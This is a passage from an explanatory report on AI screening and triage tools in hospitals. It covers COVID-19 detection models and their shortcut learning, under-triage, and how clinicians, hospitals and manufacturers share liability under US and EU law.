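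Sorting by the score would have prevented a good deal of exposure if the manufacturer's figures held, but very little at 65% and 65%. Real wards would not match these numbers, because doctors also used symptoms and blood tests, and sharing a bay doesn't always lead to infection.

In the favourable case, 138 of the 164 exposed patients are people the software wrongly flagged. If the hospital could give every flagged patient a single room until the swab result came back, only about 26 patients would be exposed. That would take 298 single rooms per 1,000 patients, which few hospitals would have had in April 2020. But it suggests that what a hospital does with flagged patients can matter as much as the flag's accuracy.

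### Blood tests and vital signs in Oxford

Soltan and colleagues built screening models, called CURIAL, that use measurements emergency departments take from nearly every seriously ill arrival, rather than images. CURIAL-Lab combines vital signs with routine blood tests, which take about an hour. CURIAL-Rapide needs only vital signs and a full blood count, which a small analyser in the department can produce in 10 minutes. Counts of certain white blood cells influenced the models' predictions most, along with a marker of inflammation in CURIAL-Lab.

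The training data had a similar flaw to the qXR test, since all 114,957 uninfected visits dated from before the pandemic. The testing was much better. Soltan and colleagues ran the models on 72,223 patients at four NHS trusts. The three outside trusts contributed all adult emergency admissions with a blood test on arrival and a confirmatory swab, so a model that had only learned to tell pre-pandemic visits from later ones would have failed there.

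The developers had set the threshold in training to catch 90% of infections. The models caught fewer at the outside trusts, with 84% at Portsmouth, the best result, and 74% at Bedfordshire. CURIAL-Lab's specificity, by contrast, was higher at Bedfordshire (85%) than at Portsmouth (71%). A hospital that installed the software with the preset threshold could therefore not assume 90% sensitivity.

The screening tool is intended to rule out COVID-19 quickly, so that patients can go to an uninfected ward without waiting for laboratory results. Soltan and colleagues emphasise that at least 98% of unflagged patients were uninfected. That figure is high largely because prevalence was low. In Birmingham, 4.3% of all patients and 1.2% of unflagged patients were infected. If prevalence were 40% and the tool were as accurate as it was in Portsmouth, about 13% of unflagged patients would be infected,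 which is too many to send them straight to an uninfected ward.

Soltan and colleagues also proposed combining the software with lateral flow tests, swab tests that give a result on the spot. These almost never raised a false alarm but caught only 57% of infections. Under the proposal, patients with a positive rapid test go directly to a COVID-19 ward. Those flagged only by the software go to a separate area with extra precautions until the laboratory result arrives, and those with two negative results go to a ward for uninfected patients. When the researchers applied this pathway to the records of 3,207 Oxford admissions, the share of infections caught rose to 88% with CURIAL-Rapide. Per 1,000 admissions, that would mean about 13 missed infections instead of 48, but also roughly 180 false alarms instead of 2. The separate area makes this trade-off acceptable because it keeps most of the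 false alarms away from patients with a confirmed infection.

Finally, they ran CURIAL-Rapide live at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford between February and May 2021, without showing doctors the predictions. Infection had become rare by then, and only ten of the 436 patients with a laboratory swab tested positive. The published percentages imply that eight of those ten were included in the accuracy comparison. The counts below are calculated from the same percentages.

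| | Median time from arrival | Infections recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIAL-Rapide | 45 minutes | 7 of 8 | 52 |
| Lateral flow test | 61 minutes | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| First doctor's judgement | not measured | 6 of 8 | 53 |

The laboratory result took 7 hours and 37 minutes, so the time saving is well supported, but eight infections are far too few to measure sensitivity.

Soltan and colleagues highlight that the software correctly cleared 31 of the 53 patients whom doctors had wrongly sent to the suspected-COVID area. This is true but one-sided, because the software must also have wrongly flagged about 30 patients whom the doctors had rightly cleared. It raised 52 false alarms, and only 22 of them were for patients the doctors had also wrongly suspected. Replacing the doctors' judgement with the software's would therefore have moved 31 uninfected people out of the suspected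 area and about 30 others in. The hospital would benefit only if it used the software to clear patients the doctor suspected and ignored it otherwise, and it would then have to accept missing any infections that the doctor caught and the software did not. Because doctors never saw the score, the study can't show how they would have combined it with their own judgement.

### Hundreds of models, few of them usable

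CURIAL's testing was unusual. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a review that was repeatedly updated and covered 731 models or tests of models by its final version in 2022. The last update assessed 606 that predict who will catch the disease or become seriously ill, and rated 545 of them at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. The most common problems were samples that were too small and inadequate evaluation. An earlier update that still included diagnostic models rated every one it covered at high or unclear risk.

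Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed only models that use chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020 and kept the 61 that described their methods well enough to assess. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

Of the 37 deep learning papers that passed the screening, 29 had not tested the model on data from another source. Many papers used public image collections that anyone could contribute to, so no one could be sure that the patients labelled positive had COVID-19. Some used children as the uninfected group, which allows a model to score well by telling adults from children. One paper claimed to test its model on outside data, but that dataset included the model's training images.

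The verdict covers research papers up to October 2020, so it doesn't show that every product in use was worthless. The review would have left out a product whose only published test was on the manufacturer's website, but that omission isn't evidence that the product worked.

### Models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed how a model can look accurate without recognising much disease. Following the method of several well-known papers, they took X-rays of infected patients from a public collection of 408 images, many of them figures from scientific articles, and X-rays of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. Every difference between the two sources therefore coincided with infection status, so the model could learn to recognise either the source or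 the disease.

The models did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then mapped which parts of each image influenced the result. The lungs mattered, but so did the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right, the arrows from published figures, and the edges of the picture.

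The researchers edited the images to check whether these marks drove the predictions. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose when they swapped in a side marker typical of the images from infected patients, and when they moved the collarbones to the top of the picture, as if the patient had been positioned differently. Swapping random patches of the same size as the markers had less effect.

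DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at another hospital, the usual remedy, isn't sufficient because some shortcuts work in many places. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back, and others standing, from back to front. A model that has learned to recognise X-rays taken in bed will do fairly well wherever COVID-19 patients are sicker than the rest. In an emergency department, it might then flag anyone too ill to stand, including people with heart failure, and miss an infected patient who is well enough to stand.

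qXR was probably less exposed to this problem because its score came from findings that the software had learned to recognise before the pandemic. Its developers tuned only the final step, on 600 X-rays. But their test again took infected and uninfected images from different periods, and possibly from different hospitals, so some of the 91% could reflect the source of the images.

Better data help prevent models from learning shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that detect whether a dataset contains a given shortcut. The programs detected differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, an early open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers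 free software that checks X-rays for problems before anyone trains a model on them.

### When test results came faster

Most of these tools lost their purpose once hospitals could get swab results quickly, because a fast prediction of infection adds little when a reliable result arrives nearly as fast. Wynants and colleagues stopped reviewing diagnostic models because testing had become widely available after the summer of 2020.

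Software that looks for pneumonia has held up better than software that tries to identify COVID-19, because an X-ray can show pneumonia directly but gives only weak evidence of which virus caused it. At a national COVID-19 screening facility, a model moved abnormal X-rays forward for faster reporting, which is triage AI in the ordinary sense. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* reports that it reached an area under the curve of 0.95 for pneumonia on live cases. The two commercial products that tried to identify COVID-19 reached 0.60 and 0.68. A San Diego case reported by the BBC shows the advantage of looking for pneumonia of any cause. Software running on every chest X-ray flagged early pneumonia in a patient who had come for another reason, and the doctors then ordered a swab, which was positive.

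qXR itself moved on to other diseases. The 2023 version gives separate probabilities for 22 abnormalities, and researchers have studied how to use them to flag suspected lung cancer (*Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*).

### Deciding who is seen first

Emergency departments also need to know how urgently each patient needs care, whatever the cause. Well before 2020, some had tested software that collects a patient's symptoms and history, compares them with similar cases and recommends who should be treated first. The pandemic sped up its adoption because departments were short of staff and wanted fewer people in crowded waiting rooms, according to Quartz's *Covid-19 is boosting the use of AI triage in emergency rooms*.

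The most serious triage error is under-triage, or setting a patient's urgency too low. A hospital can easily overlook it if it judges the software by overall agreement with experts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 arrivals need immediate care. If the software ranks 25 of them too low and makes 75 harmless errors elsewhere, it still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, despite under-triaging half of the patients who needed immediate care. Developers should therefore report under-triage separately for the most urgent category. Marking everyone as urgent would not solve the problem, because patients would then be seen in order of arrival.

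The prognostic models that Wynants and colleagues reviewed suggest how hard it is to predict which patients will get worse, even for a single disease. They compare models by the C index, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who later gets worse than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among the studies at low risk of bias, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 on their developers' own data. When researchers tested models on outside patients, scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. A few of these models performed adequately, including the PRIEST score, which was designed for emergency patients with suspected COVID-19.

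The harm from under-triage depends on who is watching the patient. A nurse in a waiting room may notice that someone has become pale or confused and move them forward. A person at home who asks a symptom checker or chatbot whether to go to hospital lacks that protection. If they are told to wait until morning, the only check left is their own sense that something is wrong, which the advice may lead them to dismiss.

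## Who answers for a false alarm, a missed finding or a delay

A patient may sue if software ranked their case too low, or if a doctor ignored its warning. The possible defendants are the clinician, the hospital that chose the software and its settings, and the manufacturer. Courts have long dealt with doctors who miss findings, but they have much less experience with software that decides what doctors look at first.

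### What the patient has to prove

Most claims against doctors are for negligence. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that in both American and German law the patient must generally prove that the doctor had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts decide whether there was a breach by applying the standard of care, which is what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances with the knowledge and resources available.

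Missing an abnormality is not in itself a breach of duty, because competent radiologists overlook some. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* separates an understandable failure to see a lesion from a negligent one, but warns that the distinction is hard to explain to a jury. Once someone has pointed out a tumour on an old scan, everyone in the courtroom can see it, and this hindsight bias works against the radiologist.

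Claims about delay often depend on proving causation. Courts commonly require the patient to show that, more likely than not, they would have avoided the harm without the error. By the earlier estimate for stroke, about 12 patients in 100 lose some of the benefit of treatment when it is delayed by an extra 45 minutes. Those 12 are harmed, but none of the 100 can show that they were probably one of the 12. Triage software could therefore harm a number of patients without any of them being able to win a case, although some US states allow claims for a lost chance of a better outcome.

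A claim against the manufacturer usually falls under product liability. The patient then has to show that the product was defective, but in many legal systems need not show that anyone was careless.

### Who could have prevented each error

The table shows what each party could have checked or controlled. It is a practical guide to responsibility and doesn't describe the law of any one country.

| Error and use | The clinician could check | The hospital controls | The manufacturer controls |
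|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, triage | The flagged scan, but not the scans it overtook | Threshold; who receives alerts | Accuracy of the stated false alarm rate |
| False alarm, diagnostic | The marked spot, earlier scans, a colleague's opinion | Threshold; review before a recall or biopsy | Warnings about common causes of false marks |
| False alarm, rule-out | The scan, read as usual | Threshold; staffing for the extra readings | Accuracy of the stated specificity |
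| Missed finding, triage | The whole scan, once it is open | Enough time to read unflagged scans carefully | A clear list of the conditions covered |
| Missed finding, diagnostic | The whole scan, without relying on a clean result | Training; whether readers see the AI first | Stated sensitivity for each type of finding |
| Missed finding, rule-out | Nothing, if no one reads the scan | The decision to drop the reading; threshold; audits | Sensitivity; limits on suitable patients |
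| Delay, triage | The request form, calls from the ward, time already waited | Staffing; a cap on waits; choice of devices | Reports of scans the software failed to process |
| Delay, diagnostic | Whether the report is waiting for the AI result | A backup for when the software is slow or down | Processing time; reliability |
| Delay, rule-out | Whether the patient's symptoms fit a "normal" report | A way to reopen a cleared scan | Sensitivity; warnings after known failures |

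Clinicians have the most control over false alarms and missed findings when they use AI for diagnosis, because they have the scan open in front of them. Under full rule-out, no radiologist reads the scan, so only a referring doctor who doubts the result can ask for another look.

A false alarm in triage is the least likely of these errors to reach a court. A patient whose scan waited behind another person's false alarm would rarely learn why. Mahalingam and Davis, two radiologists at Yale, argue in *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* (Radiology Business) that most practices could accept a few false positives in exchange for faster reports.

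### An unflagged haemorrhage, read hours late

Suppose an outpatient's routine head CT shows a subdural haemorrhage. The software doesn't flag the scan. A radiologist opens it about four hours later and reports it correctly, but by then the patient has collapsed at home.

In the busiest department of the queueing example, an unflagged scan waited 235 minutes on average, compared with 190 without the software. On those figures, the software accounts for about 45 minutes of the wait and a shortage of radiologists for the other three hours. If the patient's lawyer blames only the software, the claim depends on whether those 45 minutes mattered. The hospital could work out how long the software delayed this patient's scan from its records of which flagged scans overtook it and how long each took to read.

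The radiologist is hard to blame if they did not choose the reading order, had no sign that the scan was urgent and read it correctly. They are easier to blame if they had information that the software lacked, such as a request form mentioning a fall in a patient on blood thinners, or a call from the referring doctor asking for the result. The US regulation on triage software keeps the ordinary standard of care as the default for every case, so the software's list would be a poor excuse for ignoring that call. A senior radiologist who approved the workflow may also have to defend that decision, even if a colleague read the scan.

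The manufacturer can reply that its software has a stated sensitivity of 95%, so 5 missed cases in 100 are normal. One miss is therefore weak evidence of a defect. The patient would have a better claim if the software regularly performed below its stated figures, as one of the two stroke products did in the hospital study by Kunst and colleagues, or if the instructions did not mention a type of bleed that it often missed. If the patient instead had a subarachnoid haemorrhage and the hospital had no device for that condition, the software made no error.

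The hospital looks the most exposed to liability. In the Hamburg simulation, a cap on waiting time shortened the longest waits and barely changed the average wait for a collapsed lung, so a hospital that left out the cap would have trouble explaining why. It could defend its staffing more easily, because the standard of care takes account of available resources.

In the same debate over triage, however, Tanwar and Bodduluri of the University of Alabama at Birmingham warn that when software fails to flag a critical case, dividing responsibility between the clinician, the institution and the vendor can become complicated. They also argue that practices with round-the-clock cover seldom have long reading lists any more. If so, the hospital would take on this legal uncertainty for a small gain in speed.

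### A correct mark that the radiologist dismissed

Suppose diagnostic AI marks a lung nodule on a chest X-ray. The radiologist decides it is a blood vessel and reports the X-ray as normal, and months later the patient learns that the nodule was cancer. The manufacturer has an easy defence because its software was right. The dispute will mostly be about whether a competent radiologist would have taken the mark seriously.

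Radiologists routinely have to dismiss AI marks. On the disputed X-rays in LungIMPACT, about two in three of the software's marks were false, so a radiologist who acted on every mark would send many healthy people for CT scans. But a court sees only the case in which dismissing the mark was a mistake. The evidence may be easy to find because, according to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI findings with the images.

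The patient would still have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. In LungIMPACT, a normal report on an X-ray that the software had marked was associated with a diagnosis about 68 days later. That delay might not matter for some tumours, but for others it could mean palliative care instead of surgery.

### How mock jurors assigned blame

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI result changes people's judgment of a radiologist. In their 2025 experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. In every version, the patient or family sued the radiologist, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

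The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One had no AI. In the others, the AI either missed the finding too or flagged it correctly, with or without a statement about how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
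|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist missed a finding that the AI had correctly flagged, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13 for the cancer. When the AI missed the finding too, this reduced blame on the radiologist little or not at all. With roughly 130 people in each group, a difference of 6 or 7 points could easily be chance, so a small reduction remains possible. For the same reason, the experiment shows a clear effect of disclosing error rates only for the brain bleed.

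Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". If that is right, learning about AI's errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it.

The disclosed rates were a false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) of 50% and a false omission rate (the share of unflagged cases that have the disease) of 1%. These are close to the 51% and 0.6% in the 1,000-scan example. But it is debatable whether they should have helped the radiologist so much. A flag that is right half the time is a strong reason to look again, so a 50% false discovery rate makes dismissing the flag in the brain bleed case harder to defend. The 1% false omission rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because if 1% of patients have a bleed, software that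 never flags anyone has the same rate.

A fairer presentation would give jurors both the error rate and the number of patients with the disease. Ideally the figures would come from the hospital where the error happened, not from the manufacturer's tests.

### When the radiologist read the scan first

In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

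In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, they read it first without the AI, then again after seeing the flag. Among people given the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) given the double-reading version. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes this difference as "almost 50% more likely", but the counts give 41%.

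Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct flag. The 53% who blamed the radiologist is slightly below the 56% who blamed a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, though comparing separate experiments is risky. The follow-up also can't separate the effect of taking more care by reading the scan twice from the effect of forming an opinion before the software could influence it. It is unknown whether the procedure would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the finding (AJMC, 2026).

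A screening programme with a second-look prompt, like the one in PRAIM, already works much like the double-reading version. A visible triage flag works like the single-reading version, because the radiologist sees it before opening the scan. Hiding the flag until the radiologist has finished the report would allow a second look. Hiding it permanently would protect the radiologist from bias, but a missed bleed could then lead to an awkward court case, because the hospital's software had flagged it and nobody had told the radiologist. The radiologist would have a reasonable defence, and the hospital would have to justify hiding the flag.

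Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, told Penn State that fear of blame gives radiologists reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face extra tests and anxiety. The harm could be large in breast screening, where only about one in 39 women whose mammograms the software marked in MASAI's interim data turned out to have cancer.

### Would medical experts judge differently?

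In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries weigh the opinions of experts hired by each side. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore compared German physicians with members of the public in both countries. Their case concerned chemotherapy rather than imaging. A patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had either followed or rejected the AI's advice.

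Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision. Arranging the averages by the dose that the patient received makes the effect of the AI's advice easier to see:

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
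| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

American participants rated the same dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Among German physicians, the AI's recommendation made a larger difference for the nonstandard dose, about 0.8 points. All three groups gave their lowest rating to a physician who rejected the AI's advice to follow standard care, so lay jurors are not the only people who blame doctors for overruling AI.

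The American results show the same pattern as *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 adults, so the pattern has lasted through several years of rapid change in AI. However, Tacconelli and colleagues had only 248 German physicians. Choosing a dose also differs from missing a finding, because a physician who rejects treatment advice has at least considered it, while a radiologist may not see a bleed even after someone points it out.

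### Mock verdicts and real claims

These results come from experiments and are not case law. The participants read a short scenario, heard no witnesses and did not have to agree on a verdict with other jurors. They did not decide who should pay or how much, and in the imaging experiments they judged only the radiologist, not the hospital or the manufacturer.

Published verdicts on imaging AI are hard to find. According to Penn State, most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to court take years. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who studied lawsuits in the Chicago area, found that the first suit came more than 10 years after ultrasound was introduced, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI. The FDA authorised the first triage product in 2018, so similar gaps would put the first suit over imaging AI between 2022 and the end of the decade. That suit could already have happened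 without producing a public decision.

AI cases are most likely to arise where they resemble ordinary radiology claims. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic error featured in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and radiology payments averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025. A dismissed AI mark fits the pattern of diagnostic error claims much better than a delay caused by sorting. However, about half of the radiology claims involved outpatients, whose routine scans tend to wait longest.

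### European law

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices are high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most of them. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who gives the example of an algorithm that analyses scans "to flag or diagnose diseases". The Act therefore treats triage AI and diagnostic AI alike, while the FDA puts them in separate classes.

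Software that sorts patients in an emergency department can also become high-risk through the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a system may also be a medical device.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU postponed both dates in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm CMS. An emergency triage program that counts as a medical device may therefore get eight more months to comply.

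Soares (2026), writing in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* before the amendment passed, points out that the Act does not apply retroactively. A system already on sale before its deadline need not comply unless the manufacturer changes it significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. If the rule works as described, it could exempt much of the software that hospitals use now, including the mammography program that Vara had certified in September 2026 to report normal screens on its own.

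Manufacturers argued that only device law should govern medical devices. They failed, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets the Commission waive duties in the Act when device law gives equal protection. It also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI intended only for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency. A manufacturer might try to claim this exclusion for a sorting feature inside a larger imaging system, but a feature meant to get a haemorrhage treated before it does damage reduces a risk to health. Manufacturers can't claim the exclusion for software that is itself a medical device.

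Human oversight is one of the high-risk duties. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Hospitals count as "deployers", whose duties include correct use, human oversight and monitoring (Homo Digitalis, 2025). Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements fit triage and diagnostic AI fairly well. In full rule-out, nobody sees the result, so nobody can override it, and oversight would have to come from audits and the power to switch the software off. It is unclear whether regulators would accept that as enough.

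The AI Act does not itself compensate patients. That is the job of national negligence law and the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which member states must apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive makes several changes that could help patients:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless.
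- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
- If a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient.

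A product that breaches mandatory safety rules is also presumed defective, so the AI Act's duties may matter in patients' claims. The directive leaves open how to judge software that is wrong at a known rate. A court will have to decide whether a patient is entitled to expect more than 95% sensitivity, and whether the answer differs when no doctor reads the scan.

The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

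### American law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for medical devices. Patients sue clinicians and hospitals under state malpractice law, and FDA clearance does not determine whether a clinician met the standard of care.

Clearance doesn't generally protect the manufacturer from lawsuits either. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that had reached the market through a 510(k), the usual route for the radiology software classes. Manufacturers of devices that pass the FDA's more demanding premarket approval have much stronger protection under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

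The manufacturer has other defences. In many states, it meets its duty to warn about a medical product by warning the clinician, who then has to act on the warning. Some courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found a similar reluctance there to hold developers liable for healthcare AI.

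The FDA's labels can matter in these cases. In a 2022 letter, the agency told providers not to use stroke flags in place of a radiologist's interpretation. If a stroke team relied on the flags alone and missed an occlusion, the patient's lawyer could cite the letter as evidence that the risk was well known, and the manufacturer could cite it to argue that the team had misused its product. The manufacturer's argument would be weaker if the product's phone display hid or omitted the warning, which the ACR found such displays often do.

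### Can clinicians fairly answer for outputs they can't inspect?

Traditional doctrine places liability on clinicians, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. Several professional bodies would keep them responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American physicians, said in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting them. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) likewise calls final supervision by a radiologist indispensable.

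One argument for holding the clinician responsible is that clinicians can often check an output without understanding the algorithm. Most radiologists couldn't reconstruct an MRI image from the raw signal, but they still answer for how they read it. Similarly, when an AI draws a box around a lung nodule, the radiologist can look at the nodule and judge the finding. Having one responsible person also helps the patient, who otherwise faces several organisations blaming one another.

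Critics reply that the software's opacity matters most when something has gone wrong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that if nobody can tell why the software made an error, it is harder to establish what caused the harm or whether to blame the physician or developers who tested the software badly. A clean result also gives the radiologist no particular spot to check, so they can verify it only by reading the whole scan. The mock-juror experiments suggest that jurors blame radiologists for overruling a correct flag but give them no clear credit for agreeing with a wrong result.

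Radiologists are divided over who should answer for errors involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

The critics are persuasive about the order of reading and about rule-out, where the individual clinician has little or nothing to check, but less so about a visible mark on an open scan. Even there, a hospital that expects radiologists to catch the software's errors has to give them time to do so and tell them how often the software is wrong. In a 2024 joint statement, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advised departments to test AI tools before use and monitor them afterwards. A radiologist can't do that monitoring alone, because it takes the results of thousands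 of scans.

American Medical Association policy goes further for autonomous software, holding that developers are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept that liability, including by carrying insurance. But according to Seth, vendors currently disclaim diagnostic responsibility explicitly. A hospital that plans to let software report normal scans on its own can raise liability with the manufacturer before signing the contract. If the manufacturer will not cover the cost of a missed cancer, the hospital should expect to pay.
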